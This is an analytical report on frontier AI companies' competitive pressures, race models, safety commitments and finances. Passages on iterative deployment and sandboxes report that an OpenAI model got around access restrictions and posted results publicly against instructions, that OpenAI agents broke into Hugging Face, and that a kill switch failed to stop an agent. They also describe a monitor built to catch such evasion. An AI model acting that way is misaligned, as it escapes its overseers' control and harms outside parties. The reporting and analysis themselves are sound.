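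Marks said companies keep building because they fear less responsible competitors and because they face commercial pressure. The first reason is the argument for staying at the frontier, the second is the one critics of that argument cite, and he evidently thinks both are true. Neither explains why he himself stays. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic is trying its best is closer to a personal reason, and his research suggests another, which is that an alignment scientist who quits loses access to the models he needs to study. An employee could also sincerely believe all this and find it convenient, given what they would lose by leaving.

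### Who counts as careful

Any company can make this argument about itself. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence the technology's effects on society. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and then adopted much the same position. OpenAI also promised in the charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, but OpenAI would have to accept that the other project was careful.

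Outsiders can check some of these claims. Anthropic put about 6% of its research computing power into safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That is low for a company that justifies staying at the frontier by being unusually careful. However, one week may not be typical, and safety researchers may need less computing power than those who train new models.

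Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic launched what it called its most powerful model yet, Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that the company said its call for a slower pace was mainly about future models that could fully automate AI research. The launch was consistent with the essay, which never asked for a halt. But six days later, OpenAI held back a model for safety reasons, which makes it harder to sort the companies into careful and careless ones.

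The reply is that evaluators inside the companies will provide evidence to replace the companies' own descriptions of themselves. So far that evidence is incomplete. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomed the evaluators but complained that the companies, partly to protect trade secrets, had not given them the same full access as employees. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but thezvi found no explanation of how the company would discover this.

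### Whether staying in the race speeds it up

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, and weaker developers can train their models on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation that Amodei wants governments to restrict. Distillation weakens the prediction that powerful AI will arrive anyway, because some of the developers only four months behind are learning from the leaders' models. If the leaders stopped, these developers would probably slow down, though nobody knows by how much.

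Staying at the frontier therefore makes the world safer only if a company's care and influence reduce risk more than its presence increases it by speeding up everyone else. Amodei thinks Anthropic meets this condition, and writes that it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Neither he nor his critics can observe what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic. He admits in a footnote that a company can push others to improve without being in the lead, though less powerfully. One of his critics argues that if second place is enough for this, a careful company has less reason to release the strongest model it can.

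### Whether rivals would follow

Companies seldom stop for long, so they seldom find out what their competitors would do if they did. The clearest case of one company following another is the commitment on evaluators, which Anthropic made alone and OpenAI matched almost at once. This supports Amodei's claim about influence, but it also counts against the assumption that a company achieves nothing by going first. Taking in evaluators is far less burdensome than delaying a model, so OpenAI's quick agreement is weak evidence of how it would respond to a long pause.

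China is the harder case. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make this manageable, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If he would, then competition from rivals is his main reason for opposing a pause. But Amodei also wants the benefits of AI soon and believes people can build it safely, so he might oppose even a pause that everyone observed.

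## The view that companies already have good reason to be safe

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on X that every AI company has the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models safely at its own pace. He pointed out that Meta had held back its Muse agent, which carries out tasks for its user, for several months to make it safer, without waiting for its rivals to do the same, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Later that month he told NBC News that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

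Zuckerberg doesn't rely on incentives alone. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he wants more independent evaluators and says Meta has committed most of its computing power to products that serve people instead of to AI that improves itself. He also has an obvious interest in opposing a coordinated slowdown, since it would bind Meta too. His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July letter, but it asked only for the means to slow down, so the two may not disagree about what Meta should do now.

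### What a company stands to lose

Zuckerberg first argues that customers won't use agents that ignore their requests, so "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*). Business customers should care even more. A bank that lets an agent into its accounts needs to know it will stay within its authority, and one public failure could frighten off other banks.

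Companies also have reason to be safe because it helps them keep staff. Researchers who understand safety are scarce and can change employers, as Leike and Schulman did when they moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. A company that drives them away loses people who could make its products more reliable.

Lawsuits and regulators also give companies reason to be safe. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about the harm its platforms might do to children and teenagers. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, has also pointed to civil and criminal liability for rogue agents. He called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", but said that if the experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down," Tom's Hardware reports. A bill in Congress, the Frontier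 Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. An accident might get the bill passed, so companies that dislike it have good reason to avoid one.

The strength of these motives depends on who gets hurt. If an agent deletes a customer's files, its maker may lose the customer. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which could have happened whether or not it was a customer. The break-in hurt OpenAI's reputation somewhat, while Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion.

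Customer demand gives companies even less reason to prevent deliberate misuse. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is doing what its user wants, and the victims aren't customers who can cancel a contract. In such cases the company's reasons for caution have to be legal, reputational or moral.

The law can make a company pay for harm to the public, as Meta's settlement shows. It can also make a company change its product. Meta says the settlement would require a daily limit on teenagers' use and stronger age checks. But the settlement came long after children had started using the platforms. A company also can't pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the possible damage is large enough to bankrupt it.

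Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts the forecasts of AI catastrophe but worries about who bears the risk. In *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), she compares the people making decisions about AI to the bankers of 2008, "gambling with other people's lives more than their own". She also suspects that technology executives overestimate how well their fortunes and bunkers would protect them, in which case even fear for their own lives won't restrain them as much as it should.

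### Iterative deployment

A company that wants to be safe may not know how. OpenAI addresses this through iterative deployment, the cycle of release and repair that Robinson criticised.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, developers should practice for the jump by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2. The company now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last. Developers would then make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual release also gives society time to adjust. In another statement, OpenAI argues that people join the debate about AI more effectively once they have used it.

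OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. OpenAI had built a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model got around restrictions on outside access and posted results on a public website, although it had been told to report them only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem, and earlier models had usually given up when they hit such a barrier.

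OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. Then it replayed a few situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

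This is good evidence that using a model reveals problems that tests miss, though OpenAI is the only source and graded its own results. It is weaker evidence for releasing models to the public, because a small group of employees was enough to expose the problem. OpenAI published this account in July 2026, the same month its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The new monitor was built for a different setting, so the attack doesn't show that the monitor failed, but fixing the earlier failures hadn't prepared OpenAI for this more serious one.

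Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to how the company explained its approach, arguing that it favours release unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). Safety staff rarely have such evidence before a launch, and if release is the main way to get it, they will lose most arguments. However, OpenAI accepts that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits, and says it could then limit access to trusted users or release only things the model had helped to make.

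### Failures that nobody can undo

Robinson's more basic objection is that trial and error, as he wrote, "guarantees periodic failures", and these grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He fears an irreversible loss of control, after which there would be no next version to improve.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, but this only partly answers Robinson. A pause helps if the company notices the danger while it can still stop the system. Tom's Hardware reports that Robinson also cited an incident in which an AI "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

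Much depends on whether a small failure comes before each large one. The incidents of 2026 give OpenAI's side some support, because they were alarming but the companies could still respond. However, OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also says it borrows the idea of layered protection from aerospace and nuclear power, the sort of industries Robinson wants it to copy. He and the company seem to agree about the method but disagree about whether OpenAI practises it, which outsiders can't judge without access to the company's systems.

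Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic argue that more capable models usually follow their users' intentions better. But Nolan notes that the consequences can also be worse when these models do go wrong. Experience with OpenAI's long-running model supports both points. Teaching it to remember instructions, a useful skill in any product, also made it safer. But the persistence that made it good at hard problems also led it to work around restrictions that had stopped earlier models.

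Suppose a new model fails a fifth as often as the old one, but each failure does ten times as much damage. The expected damage per task doubles, even though most customers would find the new model more reliable.

### Disagreement and secrecy inside the company

Defenders of internal review can fairly say that an overruled objection proves very little. Companies hire testers to look for what could go wrong and object to it, and colleagues are more likely to blame them for missing a danger than for delaying a useful product. GPT-6 Cyber would look alarming in any test of hacking ability, yet the same ability helped OpenAI's researchers find the flaws in Firefox. Somebody has to weigh the danger against the benefit, and if every reviewer had a veto, the company would release very little. Some employees also like how quickly OpenAI makes decisions. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, published on calv.info,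 a former employee praises the company's readiness to change direction when it gets new information.

This describes ordinary launch disputes well but fits the best-known critics less well. Robinson oversaw safety reports for launches that went ahead, and Coxon's job was to make models more capable. Marks says concern increases with seniority, which is hard to explain by pointing to testers who see only the risks. Outsiders have no record of the objections that executives overruled and that later turned out to be mistaken, so nobody can say how often the executives were right.

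Companies also have good reasons to keep these arguments private. A test report may describe a flaw in the company's security, a way around a model's safeguards, or a training method that rivals would like to copy. Publishing a weakness before engineers have fixed it helps attackers. Leaks also make colleagues less willing to share information, which was Achiam's worry about the Right to Warn letter. According to calv.info, the press regularly reported news about OpenAI before the company had told its own staff.

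But these reasons don't justify keeping everything secret. OpenAI publicly described what had gone wrong with its long-running model and how it had responded, so a company can evidently discuss a failure without giving up its most valuable secrets. However, OpenAI chose which failures to describe, and it published its account after it had a fix. An employee who wants to warn people about an unsolved problem can't wait for a fix. The Right to Warn signatories accepted that trade secrets deserve protection, so the dispute is largely about who decides what has to stay secret.

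### Critics of the warnings

If the gravest warnings are wrong, a chief executive who overrules them may be exercising good judgement. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents, which he called "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He also said that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long worried about AI.

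Other critics object to the quality of the evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning evidence could prove them wrong. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, says making a deadly virus takes more than a design, because the steps have to happen in the right order and under the right conditions, and one misplaced piece can ruin the result.

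The published probabilities also vary widely. Véliz contrasts nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200 with 89 superforecasters and other experts who put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The questions and dates differ, but that alone hardly explains the gap. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues more generally that no validated method produces such numbers, but concedes that by the time anyone has concrete evidence, it may be too late to act.

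Khlaaf's standard is good, but it also applies to the companies. OpenAI says its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. Outsiders can't test that claim either without a clear definition of "safely" and access to the models. The case for caution also doesn't depend on the risk of extinction, since someone who puts that risk at zero can still object to agents breaking into another company.

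Some critics think the warnings are self-serving. Marcus accepts that people at these companies sincerely believe them, but argues that every prediction of doom has brought the companies more investment. LeCun, by contrast, calls the talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He worries that large companies will shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*. They could do so even if the danger were real, and LeCun has an interest in preventing it because he now runs a new AI company.

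Politicians have dismissed the warnings too. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official called Coxon's claims a "doom loop" after he resigned. President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". But he also asked when business leaders had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them, which is a reason to doubt that they are requesting it for profit. Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested, so he had no shares in the company to promote.

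LeCun's criticism counts against the view that AI companies already have enough reason to be careful. He said the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. If the attack was as easy to prevent as they suggest, then having customers, a reputation and a planned share sale to protect did not make OpenAI careful enough to prevent it.

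## Does competition make companies accept more risk?

LeCun and Bessent attributed the attack on Hugging Face to bad engineering and bad management, but neither explains why a company with so much to lose would be careless. It may have been hurrying to compete with rivals. Nobody can test this properly, because that would require comparing OpenAI with an identical company that had no rivals. Researchers have instead used mathematical models of a race and, in 2026, an experiment on volunteers. The companies have also described, in their charters and safety frameworks, some of what they would do differently because of a competitor.

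### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

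In the model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The payoff when a rival succeeds depends on enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level and are equally likely to win. If one team cuts its precautions slightly, it becomes a little more likely to win, which it values more if it has strong enmity, meaning it hates losing to a rival. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if that team wins, because a loser's precautions don't matter. A team wins half the time when there are two teams and a fifth of the time when there are five, so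 the added danger matters less to it with five, while the boost to its chances stays the same. More teams and stronger enmity therefore both lead to fewer precautions. The equilibrium safety level is the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. When maximum capability and enmity are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

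Knowing more about teams' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak knows it will probably lose unless it takes risks. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader worries that the runner-up could overtake it by taking even fewer precautions. The leader therefore cuts its own precautions until overtaking it would be too dangerous to be worthwhile. Its safety level ends up equal to its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow.

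The formulas give these chances of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

However, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. The race can also be safer when every team knows all the capabilities than when each knows only its own, if capability and enmity between teams both matter little. But it is never more dangerous for teams to know no one's capability, including their own, than to have either kind of knowledge.

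In the model, the race has one finish line and each team chooses its precautions only once. Real companies release an AI system, see what their rivals do and release another. A real company that comes second can also cause an accident, which the model rules out.

### How much it matters to be first

The race model assumes a large prize for the winner. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies sometimes do better by entering a market late, because they can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for clearer regulations. If this were true of AI, companies would have less reason to skimp on safety.

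They also doubted that AI development has a finish line, and described a race in which companies compete forever to stay slightly ahead. That looks closer to the situation in 2026, when a lead is worth a lot but lasts only months, so the pressure to hurry returns with each new model.

All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. They believed that many AI companies would prefer to take less risk than competition pushes them to take, and called this a collective action problem: every company would be better off if all were careful, but each loses ground by being careful alone. They thought cooperation was more likely if:

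- companies trust each other;
- everyone gains a lot when all of them cooperate;
- a company that is careful alone doesn't lose much;
- a company that cheats doesn't gain much;
- everyone loses heavily if nobody cooperates.

Askell and colleagues assumed that companies cared only about profit so that they could study a kind of worst case. They didn't believe the assumption, and warned that it can be self-fulfilling. OpenAI also warned publicly, in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), that competition could cause companies to underinvest in safety.

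### An invented example

A company that delays may lose its place to a rival, and one that causes an accident may not pay for all of the damage. These two pressures are easy to confuse. The example below uses invented numbers to show how they combine.

Suppose finishing first is worth 100 to a company and finishing second is worth 40. If the company launches now, it has a 60% chance of finishing first and an expected payoff of 76. If it delays for more safety work, its chance of finishing first falls to 30% and its expected payoff falls by 18, to 58.

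The delay also cuts the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 1%. An accident would cause harm of 2,000, of which the company could pay at most 100. The delay therefore saves society 80 on average, but saves the company only 4. The company would give up 18 by delaying, so it launches.

If both companies delay and their order doesn't change, the 18 no longer applies. Each company still saves 4, so it now has a selfish reason to prefer the delay. Either one might do even better by promising to wait and then secretly carrying on, so inspectors matter to any such agreement.

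A company might also delay alone if doing so reduced its chance of finishing first by only five percentage points. The delay would then cost it 3, less than the 4 it would save. A court could also lead the company to delay by making it pay more after an accident. The company would delay if it expected to pay more than 450 and had that much money, even though 450 is well short of the full 2,000.

The example leaves out several factors. A delay also means lost sales, idle staff and a longer wait for customers who would find the product useful. The rival might cause an accident too, and if it is more careless, society gains less than 80 when the careful company steps back. That concern is behind the argument for staying at the frontier. An accident might also drive away customers and make finishing first less valuable. Executives may also care about the harm itself, regardless of what their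 company would have to pay.

The example also assumes that everyone agrees on the 5% and the 1%, but people in a real launch dispute often disagree about those numbers. A tester who thinks the risk is 5% and an executive who thinks it is 2% could share the same values and still reach different decisions.

### Harm that a company can't pay for

Real companies have a limit like the 100 assumed here. Anthropic, for example, is a Delaware corporation, so its shareholders ordinarily risk only the money they invested. If a court ordered the company to pay more than it had, the company would go bankrupt and the victims would bear the rest of the loss.

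Frontier companies are valuable enough to pay for most accidents. Anthropic's valuation reached $800 billion in April 2026 (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). But a valuation mostly reflects the profits investors expect, which a company can't use to compensate victims now. An accident that met OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" would probably also destroy much of the company's value when it needed money for compensation.

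Insurance can increase what victims receive, but only for harm that insurers are willing to cover and have the funds to pay for, and it would be useless against human extinction.

The company might not pay even for smaller accidents. Askell and colleagues noted that it was unclear who should be liable when an autonomous system harms the public. They compared the problem to a car with faulty brakes, which can injure pedestrians who didn't choose the car. Buyers, unlike pedestrians, can demand better brakes, but only if they know about the fault, and few customers can judge how safe a complex AI model is.

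### Newer models of the race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, more of those resources go to speed. Above a certain number, companies race even though each expects to lose, on balance, from building artificial general intelligence. Racing can be rational even then, because a company that stops is presumably still exposed to a disaster caused by a rival.

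Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure the two pressures in the invented example. In the paper's scenario, three companies move from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. The first company to reach the more advanced AI has the best chance of winning a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out what all three own.

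When the companies race, they use half their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their combined profits, they use 0.06%, take 69 months and run a 6% risk. The rule doesn't count harm to anyone outside the companies, so three firms that cared only about their own money would still choose to go almost four times as slowly if each could be sure that the others would too.

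Gan explains the gap by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company accepts it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough. A racing company accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least 8.3%. Of that 8.3%, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience for profit, 0.5 from ignoring the danger that the company's speed creates for the other two companies, and 7.5 from the fear of losing the prize.

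These figures are less precise than they look. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research, then made the contest for the prize strong enough to produce that result. The 7.5 points are what the contest has to contribute if that assumption is right, so they aren't evidence that real companies are this afraid of losing. The contest's share of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule also depends on which of the two pressures one removes first. It is 91% if one removes the contest first, and 39% if one first makes each company count all the danger it creates.

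Gan had every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The risk fell from 75% to about 54%, but the companies offset some of the extra safety by going faster. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026 to do little to slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. A company that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down less than it does, if at all.

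Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable firm gets too far ahead of safety, both face a disaster that would end their profits forever. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, each holds back out of self-interest, even without regulation. In between, either outcome is possible, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

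That middle range fits Amodei's and Altman's professed willingness to slow down together. The high range fits their companies' behavior less well. Judging by the model, executives who believed that a disaster was likely and would destroy their own business would already have slowed down a great deal. Perhaps they think the danger is moderate or still far off, or perhaps they expect a disaster to hurt mostly other people, a case the model excludes.

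The two models also differ on secrecy. In the 2013 model, teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. The results differ because a team in the older model chooses its precautions only once, so learning about a rival can only make it take more risk. If firms can watch each other and react, they can punish cheating, so each has less to gain from it. Frontier companies choose their precautions repeatedly, so the newer model is the better guide to whether they should let in outside evaluators.

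### An experiment with volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online played a racing game in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development every round. Safe development moved them forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won a prize but could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, the more likely the setback was, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

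Neither of the two predictions registered in advance held. Players facing a 90% maximum risk did not behave noticeably more safely than those facing 60%. People who had taken more risks in a separate gambling task weren't more likely to choose the unsafe option either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so, and that players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. The first pattern held up in every version of the analysis that tested it. The second was weaker, and its statistical significance depended on whether the analysis accounted for players' first moves.

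This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that competition causes people to take risks, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group without one. The unsafe option also paid 1.4 more per round whatever the opponent did, so even a player who didn't care about winning had a reason to choose it. And a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while the hardest cases in AI involve harm to other people. The most interesting finding is how players responded to an opponent's unsafe move, because frontier companies have written a similar response into their policies.

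### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence would become a race without enough time for precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building the technology first. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

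The charter also counts OpenAI's mission as fulfilled if its work helps someone else build beneficial artificial general intelligence. In the 2013 model, this amounts to zero enmity, which leads teams to take every precaution. So the clause addresses the right problem, at least in principle. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

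The clause is missing from *Our principles*, a newer statement that OpenAI's chief executive published in April (Altman, 2026). Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not promise to stop competing with anyone. Desmarais reported this as the end of the commitment to step aside, which probably goes too far. The principles don't mention the charter, and OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026. A comparison by Not For Private Gain also appears to list the commitment among those that survived OpenAI's restructuring.

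A promise can remain in force and still have little effect, since OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could build more capable models faster than it could make them safe under its own rules. The promise depended on the state of Anthropic's safeguards and applied whether or not the company was ahead of its competitors.

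Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Kaplan defended the change by pointing to rivals who were racing ahead.

In the 2013 model, when all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader behaves in much the same way and can take precautions in proportion to its lead. But such a rule requires the least of a company when the race is closest, which is when the model predicts the most danger. Anthropic can answer with its usual argument for staying at the frontier.

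Anthropic postponed training in November 2026 without waiting for its rivals, so it can still choose to delay alone. But the 2023 pledge would have given an employee who thought the safeguards were inadequate a rule to cite, whereas under the new policy that employee may also have to win an argument about how far Anthropic is ahead of its rivals.

### OpenAI's right to adjust its requirements

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would first have to confirm that the overall risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that this adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

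If anyone can already use a dangerous model with weak safeguards, releasing a slightly safer one from OpenAI may add little danger, and withholding it would deprive users of something useful for almost no benefit. This argument is plausible for a model that answers biology questions, but less so for one that might escape human control, because each additional model of that kind is another chance for something to go wrong.

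Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when OpenAI published it. Like the players in the experiment, OpenAI would be responding to a rival's unsafe move by becoming less cautious. The conditions do limit this, because if every company adopted them, none could use the clause to become the least careful. But one company that ignored them could still lead the others to lower their standards towards its own, and OpenAI's leadership would decide whether the conditions had been met.

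The clause shows that OpenAI wanted permission to lower a requirement because of a competitor, which a company without rivals would never need. It isn't evidence that OpenAI has ever done so. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), though the rewrite that followed the attack on Hugging Face may change the clause.

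## What executives and investors gain from continuing, and who can overrule them

Frontier companies have promised to pay for computing power years in advance, which gives them a reason to keep going that the race models leave out. Anthropic's promises are the easiest to examine because it had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private and has published much less.

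### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, just over half of it from the third quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to computing power rented at short notice. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, most of which was not cash spending. It had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and the recorded cost of those notes rose as the company became more valuable.

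Reports of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing vary widely, mostly because they count different things:

- **About $450 billion** is the Wall Street Journal's figure for cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, as thezvi quotes it. It includes $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, which Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage".
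- **At least $518 billion** is Reuters' figure for cloud services and computing capacity over ten years, relayed in 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*. Anthropic can't cancel about 80% of this, or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.
- **Roughly $800 billion** is thezvi's own estimate of all the computing commitments.
- **$895.4 billion** is the total in Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November. It covers leases as well as purchases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* adds that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed price, which the total leaves out.

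The last figure, which is the most complete, equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If the bills fell evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue works out at $68 billion a year. The company has ordered computing power for a much larger business than it has now, so it needs to keep growing to pay the bills.

### How expensive a pause would be

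Anthropic owes $69.8 billion of the total within 12 months, or about $8 billion every six weeks, and would still owe it during a pause. But a pause in training wouldn't waste all of the computing power, because Anthropic could use some of it to answer customers' requests. Anthropic was renting extra capacity at short notice in the summer, so it could probably find a use for the capacity that a pause freed up.

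The larger cost of a pause is probably lost customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, which thezvi considered disappointing. He blamed the slower growth partly on unpopular models and on competition from OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, a few months with a less attractive model can slow sales growth, and a long pause could slow it more.

Anthropic can still afford to stop for a while. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then expected about $79.4 billion from its public share offering, and raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to six technology companies. Together, these sums would cover its computing commitments for the next 12 months more than three times over, so a six-week delay doesn't threaten the company's survival. A pause of a year or two, which Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, would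 be much harder to finance unless existing models kept bringing in revenue.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's commitments are harder to measure. Altman wrote in November 2025 that they came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and neither comes with a public list of contracts that would let outsiders calculate how much OpenAI must pay if it slows down.

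OpenAI's investors have also attached conditions to their money. In October 2024, a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business and capped the profits that investors could receive. Investors who put in $6.6 billion that month could ask for it back if OpenAI didn't change its corporate structure within two years. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest $40 billion, but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year.

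OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, meeting the investors' deadline. The business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The deal shows that investors can tie funding to a company's decision about who controls it, although their conditions did not concern the launch of a particular model.

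Investors may get another chance to press for changes. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the state attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement. The article gives no sign that OpenAI has done so.

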